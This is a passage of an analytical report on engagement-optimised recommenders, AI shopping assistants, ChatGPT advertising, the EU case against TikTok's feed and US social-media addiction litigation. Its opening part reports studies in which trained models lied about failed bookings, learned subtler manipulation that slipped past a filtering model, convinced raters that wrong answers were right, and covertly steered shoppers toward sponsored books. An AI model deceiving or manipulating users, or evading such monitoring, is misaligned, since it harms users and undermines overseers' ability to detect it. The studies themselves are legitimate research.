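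The second remedy used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often helped, but none of the four versions tested worked best in every case. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about failed bookings, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking at all, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed this subtler behaviour, as a real customer might.

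The study's main weakness is that its users were simulated. The researchers admit that the setting with risky actions is unrealistic, because the simulated users always enjoyed the harmful choice. They also found the same general pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, but these were also small for the time, with at most 27 billion parameters. Wen and colleagues provided some evidence from real people at about the same time. They found that models trained on human ratings could learn to convince the raters that wrong answers were right.

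The GPT-4o episode is the closest parallel in a widely used product. OpenAI also rewarded thumbs-up clicks, and its tests also missed the resulting behavior. However, OpenAI describes a general change in how ChatGPT behaved and gives no sign that the model singled out susceptible people. The episode therefore confirms only the milder problem of sycophancy, and the targeting seen in the experiment remains a warning.

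Neither case required planning far ahead, as the system does when it spends ten rounds giving Maria a taste for outrage. The training conversations in the experiment lasted only one or two exchanges. Training over as many as ten steps became unstable and did not produce noticeably more harm.

### Persuading people to choose sponsored books

An assistant can also steer people because its operator has told it to. *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and Calvano, 2024) reported that chat models could shift people's choices without their noticing. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) then tested this in a realistic online shop.

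The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to an assistant based on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

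| How the shop promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Assistant showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Assistant persuaded people to choose them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Assistant persuaded, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Assistant persuaded and hid its aim | 40.7% | 9.5% |

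Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought were promoted, and their detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. Most scored zero, because only 22.3% noticed any bias when the assistant openly persuaded them, and only 14.6% did when it hid its aim.

Chatting made little difference until the researchers told the assistant to sell. It then wrote an average of 67 more words about each sponsored book than about each other book. It also attached caveats to the other books or described them flatly, and these two tactics predicted people's choices better than praise for the sponsored book did. This is only a correlation, since the assistant chose its own tactics in each conversation. The tactics may help explain why so few people noticed, because a lukewarm description is hard to recognise as a sales technique.

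Participants then chose between keeping the book and taking a dollar. In each group, between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistants created genuine conviction. But the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random from the search results, so those books should have suited people about as well as the others. The result is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a sponsor paid to promote a worse or more expensive product.

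When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of participants who kept their book fell by about five percentage points in the groups the assistant had tried to persuade, or roughly one in seven of those who had kept it. Most stood by their choice, which is some evidence that they did not feel badly misled. But about two-thirds of participants had already preferred a dollar to a book costing $7.40 on average, so many cared little about the choice. People may be harder to steer when they are choosing something that matters more to them, such as a mortgage.

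### What a label has to tell people

With the labels and warning, the share of participants choosing sponsored books was 5.7 percentage points lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. The published margins of error allow for anything from a slight increase to a fall of about 12 points, so the labels and warning may still have helped. Even a fall of 12 points would leave most of the assistant's influence intact. This comparison is less reliable than the others, because the group without labels took part in January 2026 and the group with them in February.

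A more informative notice worked better in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. The conversation moved people's views by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a notice, and by practically the same amount, 13.1 points, with a label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so the label told them nothing new.

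A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to hide its purpose. Their views moved by only 6.3 points, which suggests that people can defend themselves better when they know a chatbot's purpose. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but that disclosure by itself made no difference here.

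The book shoppers also knew that the assistant would promote some products, yet the warning helped them much less. They may have needed to see the assistant's actual instructions, including the order to persuade. They may also have minded less, since a promoted novel can still be a good read. Neither experiment can distinguish between these explanations.

*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a sycophantic chatbot. Warnings about sycophancy slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their wish to use it again. But people who saw the warnings felt just as understood and cared for, and the researchers concluded that the warnings did not reduce the chatbot's influence on them.

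### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By 21 October it had extended them to 89 countries, and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to Geo News' *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to Pakistan, 25 other countries* (2026). Only people on the Free and low-cost Go plans see the ads. Google also shows ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results.

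OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a test in which a system matched advertisements to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and the advertisements the user had reacted to before. If several advertisers fitted, the system put the most relevant first. The advertisement appeared below ChatGPT's answer with a label. In an example from Qazinform's *OpenAI expands ChatGPT ads to 26 more countries*, someone planning a marathon might ask about meals and then see an advertisement for grocery delivery.

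This makes the advertising system itself a recommender, aimed at clicks and sales. Advertisers can pay per view or per click, and in August OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that most campaigns now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as purchases. It also reported advertising revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion.

OpenAI promises that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that advertisers cannot see people's conversations. It says it keeps advertisements away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics, and from accounts it believes belong to under-18s. Users can find out why they saw an advertisement, delete their advertising data and turn off personalisation. Free users can also refuse advertisements if they accept fewer messages a day.

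If OpenAI keeps its main promise, ChatGPT's answers should not use the kind of persuasion that worked in the bookshop. ChatGPT would be more like the neutral assistant that only showed sponsored books first, which had little effect. But outsiders can't see the model's instructions or training, so they have to take the promise largely on trust. OpenAI reports that its measures of consumer trust have not fallen since advertising began, but this is weak reassurance because most of the book shoppers did not notice when an assistant was steering them.

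Advertising could also affect answers without anyone telling the model to sell. If OpenAI compared versions of ChatGPT partly by advertising revenue, it would tend to keep those that drew people into conversations about shopping. The company says it optimises answers for what is most helpful to the user. That promise would rule out this effect only if it covered how OpenAI chooses between versions as well as how it trains them.

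In September OpenAI began testing Sponsored Agents with selected American advertisers. Clicking an ad opens a conversation with an AI agent that represents the business. Resident's *OpenAI Is Turning ChatGPT Ads Into Conversations* (2026) describes a shopper who asks such an agent whether a dining table will fit in a room and how many people it seats. OpenAI labels these conversations and keeps them separate from the chat where the ad appeared. The furniture retailer Wayfair confirmed to Digiday that it was taking part and said its guardrails cover accuracy and transparency (*OpenAI's next ChatGPT ad format*).

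A Sponsored Agent is closer to the bookshop assistant that persuaded people under a "Sponsored" label, and more than half of that assistant's users chose a sponsored book. The important differences are that people have to click before the agent can talk to them, and they know which company it represents. Still, the agent appears inside an app that people also use for impartial advice, and some may extend their trust in that advice to the agent.

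### Telling an assistant what you want

Conversation also gives people an easy way to say what they want and correct mistakes, which most feeds lack. The woman who read about kidney disease because of her father could tell an assistant that she doesn't need more articles on it. Maria could state her meta-preferences, such as wanting lunch suggestions but never bars, or wanting help to enjoy jazz. Salvi and colleagues point out that an assistant could help people work out vague preferences, compare options and spot misleading claims.

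Their results only modestly support this hope. People who used an assistant were more satisfied with the experience than those who used the search page, but no more confident that they had found a book that suited them. The persuasive assistants also used the preferences people told them about to sell sponsored books, tying their recommendations to the person's tastes far more often for those books than for the others.

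Users can sometimes resist a sponsored recommendation with a simple request. In one test, most of 23 leading models recommended a sponsored flight costing about twice as much as the alternative when their operator gently nudged them to. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) built on that test and found that a short message asking for a comparison table overcame the sponsored recommendation in twelve models. A table presumably helps because it puts the prices side by side, so enthusiastic wording can't hide the difference. But the study tested models rather than shoppers, and a shopper has to think of asking. In the bookshop, more than three-quarters of the people whom the assistant openly persuaded noticed nothing that would have given them a reason to ask.

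## The European Commission's case against TikTok's For You feed

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission, the European Union's executive body, provisionally concluded that TikTok's For You feed breaks EU law. The feed shows people more of what they have already watched, even when the videos are about depression or dieting. Martin reports that officials called the finding the EU's first direct challenge to an engagement-based recommender on a major platform (*EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, 2026). One official said the investigation was "addressing a business model".

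The Commission wants TikTok to consider no longer using viewing time as a signal of what users prefer. YouTube and Kuaishou have also relied on this signal. The case tests whether a regulator can change which behaviour a platform treats as evidence of a preference.

### What the law asks of a recommender

Five articles of the Digital Services Act (DSA) matter most here. Three apply only to "very large" platforms, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. TikTok declared 135.9 million in 2023.

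| Article | Applies to | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | State the main ranking parameters in the terms and conditions, and any ways for users to change them |
| 28 | Online platforms open to minors, except small firms | Give minors a high level of privacy, safety and security |
| 34 | Very large platforms | Assess systemic risks every year, including those from recommenders |
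| 35 | Very large platforms | Reduce those risks with reasonable, proportionate and effective measures |
| 38 | Very large platforms | Offer at least one version of each recommender that does not use profiling |

Article 27 requires a platform to explain which criteria matter most and why, but not to publish its ranking weights. TikTok could comply by stating that viewing time matters a great deal. In Article 38, profiling means using personal data to predict things such as someone's interests. A feed without profiling might show everyone in a region the same popular videos. The platform doesn't have to make this feed the default, and the option does nothing for people who keep the personalised feed.

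Articles 34 and 35 reach further because they concern the effects of the ranking, though they don't ban any particular signal. They cover "foreseeable" harm as well as actual harm, so the Commission can win by showing that TikTok neglected a risk, without proving that the feed made a particular person ill. Someone suing for injury in an American court would normally have to prove that.

### One investigation, several sets of findings

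The European Commission opened the case on 19 February 2024. *Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok under the Digital Services Act* (2024) lists suspected breaches of Articles 28, 34 and 35 and of two articles on advertising records and researchers' access to data, but not of Articles 27 or 38. The Commission wanted to know whether TikTok's design encouraged addiction or drew people into "rabbit holes", ever narrower streams of similar videos. It also mentioned radicalisation, but its November announcement concentrates on mental health and body image.

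The Commission has since dealt with the subjects one at a time. It issued preliminary findings on data access in October 2025, according to Punto Informatico's *TikTok non garantisce la protezione dei minori*. In December 2025 it accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency, and the rest of the case could end the same way.

On 6 February 2026 the Commission issued preliminary findings on TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), constant new videos put people into "autopilot mode". The Commission also found that TikTok's risk assessment had ignored signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night, that its screen-time reminders were easy to dismiss, and that its parental controls demanded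 time and skill from parents. It suggested that TikTok introduce effective breaks, phase out infinite scroll and adapt the recommender. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

The European Commission's preliminary findings of 24 July, set out in *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), concern minors' accounts. Minors could make their accounts public, and TikTok could then recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to anyone. The Commission feared this would help predators and bullies find these minors, according to *EU preliminarily finds TikTok in breach of digital rules over minors’ safety* (Taştan Sevinç, 2026). The Commission wants TikTok to keep minors' videos out of the For You feed. Measuring viewers' preferences more accurately would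 not help, because the danger is to the person in the video.

### Repeated viewing read as interest

The November findings concern the ranking itself. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a feed that recommends more content on a subject the more someone interacts with that subject. Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* explains the reasoning more fully.

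Suppose Lena, who is 16, stops at a video about a strict diet. TikTok plays one video at a time, so it can gauge her interest in each one by how long she watches before swiping, even if she never presses a button. It treats her long viewing as a sign of interest and shows her another diet video. If she watches that too, it has more evidence of that interest. Each video may comply with TikTok's rules, but the Commission says that repeated exposure of this kind may deepen sadness, anxiety or dissatisfaction with one's body, and may worsen an existing eating disorder.

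Lena may have kept watching because the video upset her, in which case TikTok has misjudged what she wants. Or she may be drawn to diet videos and wish she weren't, as Maria is with videos of arguments in car parks. The Commission's argument applies to both cases.

TikTok already has measures to vary the feed, but the Commission thinks they don't reduce repetition enough. TikTok does not publish its rules, but a hypothetical rule against showing two diet videos in a row would still allow up to 50 in every 100. A stricter hypothetical limit of one in every five would still allow up to 40 a day for someone who watches 200 videos a day.

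The Commission also found that the "not interested" button may have too little effect, because TikTok gives more weight to viewing time than to people's explicit choices. Suppose the feed predicts that Lena will watch a diet video for 40 seconds and a travel video for 15, and gives each video one point per second. If pressing "not interested" takes 10 points off later diet videos, the next one scores 30 and still ranks above the travel video. The penalty would have to be more than 25 points for the travel video to rank first.

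Other weights are possible. With X's weights from August 2026, a 1% predicted chance of someone pressing "not interested" cancels 108 seconds of predicted viewing (0.01 × 43.2 ÷ 0.004). This doesn't show that X's button works better, because the weight applies to the predicted chance of a click rather than to an actual click.

### TikTok's own assessment of the risk

TikTok acknowledged much of the problem in its published risk assessment for 2025, which Isola (2026) examined in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company accepts that recommendations based on past engagement can narrow what people see. It also accepts that repeatedly watching permitted videos may harm well-being, and calls such videos "Concentrated Content".

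The assessment is much vaguer about how large the risk is. TikTok gives a single set of ratings to all "Online Engagement Risks", a category that also includes excessive use, social comparison and dangerous challenges. It rates their severity as medium-high and their probability as likely, and lowers the overall risk from medium-high to medium after accounting for its safeguards. TikTok provides little information on how often similar videos follow after someone watches a first video about, say, self-loathing, whether they get more extreme, and whether they keep the person watching.

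TikTok's main safeguard, which it calls dispersion, is for its models to avoid recommending a series of similar videos on sensitive themes. The company does not say how much repetition it allows. To support its lower rating, it cites removals of videos that broke its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits. TikTok could remove every forbidden video and still show Lena dozens of permitted ones about dieting, so Isola is right that the removal figures don't show whether dispersion works.

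She also points out that TikTok measures its user controls by how many people adopt them. Many people could use a control that has no effect. TikTok may have given the Commission better evidence in private, since the investigation also drew on internal data and documents. But the public assessment doesn't contain the figures needed to judge the safeguards.

### What outside tests have found

Several groups have tested whether watching sad videos leads TikTok to recommend more of them. In 2021 the Wall Street Journal ran automated accounts that were programmed to signal interests mainly by lingering on videos, including one that lingered on sad videos. After about 36 minutes and 224 videos, 93% of the videos TikTok showed that account were about sadness or depression. TikTok objected that people have more varied interests than a bot, which is a reasonable point because the account was programmed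 to pursue one theme.

Amnesty International's 2023 report *Driven into Darkness* used more than 30 automated accounts posing as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States. After five or six hours, nearly half of the videos shown to accounts with an interest in mental health were on that subject and potentially harmful, about ten times the amount shown to accounts without that interest. Further research in France in October 2025, mentioned in Amnesty International's *European Commission must urgently enforce landmark law to stop TikTok’s addictive harms* (2026), found that the feed still drew young people into videos romanticising self-harm and suicide.

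Other research suggests that viewing time affects the feed less than some other signals do. In 2022, Maximilian Boeker and Aleksandra Urman used automated accounts to compare several signals, and found that following an account changed the feed most, then liking a video, then watching a larger part of it. But people watch far more videos than they like, so viewing time could still have a larger total effect. The study also did not compare viewing time with the "not interested" button, which is the comparison that matters for the Commission's claim.

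Karan Vombatkere and colleagues studied the viewing histories of 347 real users in 2024. They could attribute between 30% and 50% of the first thousand recommendations to interests the users had already shown. Ordinary feeds therefore seem more varied than the feed of a bot that watches only sad videos. However, we can learn little about vulnerable people from the average, and the researchers did not measure mental-health videos in particular.

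On this evidence, the feed can concentrate on distressing subjects when an account keeps watching them, but the tests don't establish how many real people get such a feed. They also measure exposure, not harm. Someone who is already depressed may look for videos about depression, and some of these may help. TikTok could find out more by limiting repetition for a randomly chosen group of users and comparing their well-being with that of other users over several months. It would have to look separately at people with existing problems.

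### TikTok's reply and the state of the case

TikTok called the November findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *TikTok faces fine over algorithm that steers users toward harmful videos* (2026). The company said the findings distorted how its platform works and that users have "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Tiktok widerspricht Vorwüfen der EU-Kommission* (2026), TikTok also said it proactively deletes videos promoting eating disorders or self-harm and offers a feed without personalisation, as EU law requires.

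The deletions don't address a complaint about permitted videos. The unpersonalised feed is relevant to Article 38, but Lena would have to give up her recommendations on music and football to escape those on dieting. TikTok's claim about direct control is more important, and the Commission can test it. If people press "not interested" on diet videos and keep getting nearly as many, they don't have much control, even if the button is easy to find.

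The findings are preliminary. TikTok can inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine the company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, depending on how serious and long-lasting the breach was. It could also accept commitments from TikTok, as it did on advertising. As of early November 2026, the Commission had issued no final decision on the For You feed. The law sets no deadline, and the Commission took more than two and a half years to reach its preliminary findings.

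### What a feed without viewing time would lose

The Commission suggests that TikTok could, for example, rely more on explicit preferences, stop using viewing time as an indicator for recommendations, make the controls easier to use and test the algorithm regularly, according to Khaleej Times' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026). TikTok may be able to satisfy the Commission in another way.

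If TikTok stopped using viewing time to recommend videos, it would lose most of its information about users who rarely like, comment or share. For someone who watches 200 videos a day and likes four, it would have four likes to work from instead of 200 viewing times. TikTok would take much longer to find out that a new user enjoys woodworking, and might never find out if that person doesn't like, comment or share. It would probably have to show these users more videos that are popular with everyone, which could also make it harder for small creators to find an audience.

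If TikTok's feed relied on the remaining signals, comments and shares could lead it to reward provocation, as Facebook's seems to have done. Likes would carry less of that risk, but they wouldn't get Lena out of a rabbit hole if she liked the diet videos she watched.

"Viewing time" also needs a definition. TikTok could stop counting seconds and record only whether someone finished a video or swiped it away early, but those events still depend on how long the person watched. Kuaishou's older formula, for example, used predictions of a "long view" and an "effective view". A ban would change little if it allowed such categories. If it covered them, TikTok could not respond even when someone skipped every football video within a second. It might be better to let quick skips count against a subject but stop counting long viewing in its favour. Lena could then get rid of a subject by swiping,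 and she would not be shown more upsetting videos because she had stared at one.

TikTok could also remove viewing time from its ranking formula and still use it to decide which version of the formula to launch, so the Commission would need to look at the metrics TikTok uses to judge its A/B tests as well as the signals in the formula.

### Enforcing "explicit preferences"

The phrase "explicit preferences" is too vague to serve as a rule by itself. Pressing "not interested" clearly qualifies, and so would choosing subjects from a list. A like is also deliberate, but the Commission treats liking, along with watching, as an engagement signal that can lead users into a rabbit hole. The Commission would have to say whether TikTok may count likes as explicit preferences, and what TikTok should do when someone likes ten diet videos and then rejects the eleventh.

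It is also unclear how much TikTok should filter out after one click. Lena might be rejecting a single video, its creator or everything about dieting, and she might mean it for a week or for good. TikTok could ask her, although many people would ignore a menu that interrupted their viewing. If TikTok assumed the broadest meaning, someone who disliked one recipe could lose all cookery videos.

A rule about weights would also be hard to check. An inspector could see whether "not interested" outweighs viewing time in a simple formula, but a large neural network like Kuaishou's may have no single weight to inspect, because the influence of a click depends on all the other data the model has about the user.

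The wording of Article 35 offers an easier route, because it requires effective measures. Isola argues that for rabbit holes this means reducing how often, and for how long, people get harmful sequences of videos. The Commission could set up two groups of test accounts that watch diet videos for equally long, and have one group also press "not interested" on them. Suppose that in the group that doesn't press the button, 30% of the next 500 videos are about dieting. A share of 28% in the other group would mean the button barely works, while 3% would mean it works well. The Commission would still have to choose a passing mark, but it wouldn't need to know how the model produced the result. TikTok could run the same comparison with real users who agreed to take part, which would meet its objection to bots.

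Such a test would protect only people who say they want less. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely ask for more diet videos, and granting that request would increase the risk that Article 35 requires TikTok to reduce. To protect that person, TikTok would need to limit repetition regardless of what users ask for, and the Commission would have to defend overruling a stated wish.

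## American courts on feeds designed to hold attention

The European Commission can act on a foreseeable risk, but Americans who sue a platform for injury have to convince a jury that its carelessness helped make a particular person ill. In March 2026 a young woman in Los Angeles won the first such trial over social media addiction. Her lawyers had to make their case without relying on the content she had seen on the platforms, and critics doubt that this makes sense.

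### K.G.M. v. Meta and YouTube

The plaintiff, called K.G.M. in court papers and Kaley in court, began using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9. She sued Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snap in 2023, and TikTok and Snap settled before trial. According to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*, she testified that likes and notifications gave her an emotional "rush". She said addictive use contributed to her depression, suicidal thoughts and body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance.

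Kaley accused the companies of negligence in designing and running their platforms, and of failing to warn users about the risks. Her lawyers focused on endless feeds, autoplay and notifications. Android Authority's *Is the tide turning?* (2026) reports that they also argued the companies knew the dangers and had discussed the effects on children internally. Evidence of such discussions can show that a company knew about a risk and kept quiet, but not what made Kaley ill.

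Meta blamed Kaley's problems on her turbulent home life and said that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. YouTube argued that it resembles television more than social media, and that Kaley had averaged only one minute a day on Shorts, its endless feed of brief videos. That average is limited evidence because it doesn't cover the years before Shorts launched in 2020, when Kaley was about 14.

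According to Hindustan Times' *Jury finds Meta and Google liable in social media addiction trial*, Kaley had to show that the companies' negligence was a "substantial factor" in her illness. She didn't have to prove that the platforms were the main cause, and both a troubled childhood and a badly designed app can meet the test.

The jury deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days and found both companies liable on both claims. The verdict was not unanimous, but in civil cases California requires only nine of twelve jurors to agree. Jurors awarded Kaley $3 million in compensation and, after finding "malice, oppression or fraud", another $3 million in punitive damages. They assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, so Meta owes $4.2 million and YouTube $1.8 million.

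The verdict means most of these jurors thought the companies' negligence probably contributed to one person's illness. We can't infer from it how many other users the platforms have harmed. Kaley's lawyers blamed several features together, so the verdict is also little evidence of the recommender's effect on her, separate from the effects of autoplay or notifications.

### Why the lawyers argued about design

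Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, generally prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what other people post on it. If Kaley had sued because Instagram showed her a harmful video, Meta could have replied that someone else made the video. Her lawyers therefore based the case on features that Meta and YouTube had built themselves, and the judge told jurors to disregard the content of the posts and videos.

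In an earlier case, Lemmon v. Snap, parents sued Snap after their sons died in a speeding car while using a Snapchat filter that displayed how fast they were going. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the suit proceed because Snap could have made the filter safer without monitoring or changing anything its users posted.

Autoplay passes the same test fairly easily, because YouTube could stop playing the next video automatically without removing or reordering any videos. It is much harder for a recommender to pass, because it chooses among other people's posts. Making it less gripping would mean showing different posts, or the same ones in a different order.

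Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in charge of more than 3,000 related lawsuits, ruled in 2023 that Section 230 barred claims over endless feeds and algorithms that promote addictive engagement, but she allowed claims over weak parental controls and age checks. She also let some claims proceed on the theory that companies should have warned users of the risks, which a company could do without changing its ranking.

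Meta and TikTok appealed before trial, but the Ninth Circuit dismissed their appeals in August 2026, as Hamit reported in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* (2026). The judges held that Section 230 is a defence to liability and doesn't give companies a right to avoid the lawsuit. Meta can raise the issue again after a final judgment.

Other courts have read Section 230 more broadly. In February 2025 the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a claim that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. That July, a New York appeals court dismissed similar claims over a racist mass shooting in Buffalo. In both cases, though, the claims depended on the hateful posts that the killer had seen, so the plaintiffs' lawyers could not plausibly have asked a jury to ignore those posts.

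### Would anyone get addicted to drying paint?

Mike Masnick's Techdirt article *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026) argues that design and content can't be separated. Masnick imagines an Instagram with the same endless scroll, notifications and recommendations, but where every video shows paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted to it, so the content must be causing the harm. He also quotes the law professor Eric Goldman, who thinks decisions about how to present other people's posts are editorial.

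The example shows that a feed needs interesting content to hold anyone, but its design may still affect how long people watch. Suppose Maria watches car-park arguments for 40 minutes with autoplay on and 25 minutes with it off, with the same videos available both times. Autoplay accounts for 15 of the 40 minutes, even though it would account for none on a site full of drying paint. Negligence law also doesn't require the design to be the only cause of a harm.

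This reply works less well for recommenders. If Lena sued because TikTok kept showing her diet videos, a jury would have to consider what was in them to judge the danger. Her lawyers could instead complain that the ranking kept her watching too long, whatever the subject, but they would have to leave out what the videos showed, which is the most convincing part of her story. The European Commission can rely on the same facts without this difficulty.

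Masnick also worries about small websites, since even a forum that lists posts from newest to oldest has made a design choice. A jury would be unlikely to call that negligent. But a small site could go bankrupt before it reached a jury, and if judges won't dismiss design claims early, Section 230 will do less to protect it from legal costs.

### One verdict and many settlements

In June 2026 the trial judge rejected the companies' requests to overturn Kaley's verdict (MediaPost, *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict*). Meta and then YouTube appealed in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026).

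The case was a bellwether, a test case meant to help both sides estimate what thousands of similar claims are worth. No other individual's case had produced a verdict by the end of November. A young man known as R.K.C. settled with three companies and dropped his claims against Meta, and another teenager then dropped her case after settling with TikTok. Jury selection for two more plaintiffs, S.J. and K.D.B., began on 28 October. The Straits Times' *Snap settles US social media trial days after Meta* (2026) reports that Meta and then Snap settled before opening statements.

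Settlements are weak evidence of whether the platforms caused harm, because they also cap a company's costs and keep its executives and documents out of court. Meta paid two teenagers a total of $7 million, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources, cited by Morris in *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million*. The average of $3.5 million each is a little less than Meta owes Kaley.

Meta also settled with nearly every state, agreeing to limit how teenagers use Facebook and Instagram. Four of those states had taken it to trial in Oakland in August under their consumer protection laws, with a jury that would only advise the judge, as Bansal explains in *Four States Take Meta to Trial in California* (2026). The settlement came a day after Adam Mosseri, now head of Instagram, testified. The Standard's *What's the latest in US trials* (2026) puts it at up to $18 billion over ten years,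 with $5 billion depending on similar deals by YouTube, TikTok and Snap. Kanefield, Kron and Craghan give $17.1 billion in *Meta, TikTok Cases Show How AGs May Redefine Governance* (2026).

New Mexico stayed out of that deal and has won much larger sums than Kaley did, but for different wrongs. A jury and judge ordered Meta to pay more than $940 million for failing to protect children from sexual exploitation. The $25 billion penalty in October was for misleading statements about privacy and hate speech. Meta has said it will appeal both.

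More than 1,000 school districts are suing to recover the cost of handling students' problems. One in rural Kentucky was due to receive $27 million in settlements that cancelled its June trial, and cases from Charleston and Tucson are next. On 25 November a California district tried a new approach, accusing Meta, Snap, TikTok's owner and Google of racketeering. Infobae's *Un distrito escolar de California demandó a Meta, Snap, TikTok y Google* (2026) describes the district's claim that the companies cooperated on addictive features while publicly misrepresenting their safety. The district can recover three times its losses if it wins on that claim, but no court has yet tested the evidence.

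In November, the plaintiffs in the federal litigation asked the judge to punish Meta for wrongly withholding tens of thousands of internal documents as legally privileged, according to Clough's *Meta's 'Privilege Abuse' Warrants Sanctions, MDL Judge Told* (2026).

### Is a personalised feed speech?

California has also tried to regulate feeds directly through SB 976, which requires a parent's consent before a platform gives a minor an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from information about the user. Without consent, platforms can still show posts from accounts the minor has asked to see, so the law in effect favours explicit choices over preferences inferred from behaviour. It also requires default settings that limit a minor's feed to an hour a day.

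Meta, Google and TikTok argued that the law violates the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech. They relied on Moody v. NetChoice (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform's choices about moderating and compiling posts can be protected expression.

On 5 August 2026 Judge Edward Davila refused to block the law's main restrictions. Stanciuc quotes his reasoning in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech* (2026). A company that bans posts about self-harm is making a moral judgement, he wrote, but it recommends cat videos because a model predicts that the user will watch them, not because its directors think cats are good. He called such a feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests.

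The Supreme Court had not ruled out this view. In a footnote to Moody, the majority said it was not considering feeds that respond solely to how people behave online, without regard to content standards. The word "solely" is a difficulty for Davila because YouTube demotes borderline videos and Facebook has long used measures of quality, so their feeds combine predictions of engagement with judgements about content.

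The mirror comparison also leaves out the choices involved in ranking by engagement. Maria's feed reflects the forty minutes she spent watching car-park arguments because someone decided to count viewing time and how much weight to give it. Still, a company can make a business decision without expressing an opinion to anyone, and Davila's argument requires only that. Oddly, though, the argument implies that a feed designed only to hold attention might get less constitutional protection than one designed to promote good journalism.

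In 2024 the Third Circuit, an appeals court based in Philadelphia, ruled on a suit by the mother of Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old who died after TikTok recommended a "blackout challenge" video to her. Citing Moody, the judges held that TikTok's recommendations were its own expression, so Section 230, which covers other people's speech, did not protect them. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with Davila's.

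If recommendations are the platforms' own expression, as both the Third Circuit and the platforms say, the platforms could win challenges to laws like SB 976 but lose some of their protection from lawsuits. The New York court in the Buffalo case, however, said that the First Amendment would then protect them from that suit anyway.

In 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld most of SB 976 in an earlier challenge but blocked a rule that would have hidden like counts from minors by default. The same court is now considering the companies' appeal from Davila's ruling and will probably hear arguments in spring 2027. Mackey, writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights* (2026), supports the challenge, arguing that teenagers have a right to receive recommended posts. California's attorney general counters that personalised feeds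 are "habit-forming, addictive" and harm children, as quoted in MediaPost's *California To Court* (2026).

A newer law, AB 1709, takes effect on 1 January 2027 and bars platforms from giving under-16s features such as autoplay and recommended content, even if their parents agree. The three companies sued over it in November 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Social media companies sue California over new law restricting use for children* (2026). TikTok's complaint describes a mother who has set a 30-minute limit and wants her 15-year-old to discover musicians and science teachers in a personalised feed. Her example seems a fair objection to a ban that parents cannot waive, but it is less persuasive against SB 976, which would let her consent.

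### How much use is overuse?

People can spend hours on an app because they enjoy it or because they lack the self-control to stop. To separate these two causes, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song ran an experiment on about 2,000 American adults with Android phones, reported in *Digital Addiction* (2022). The experiment tracked how long participants spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

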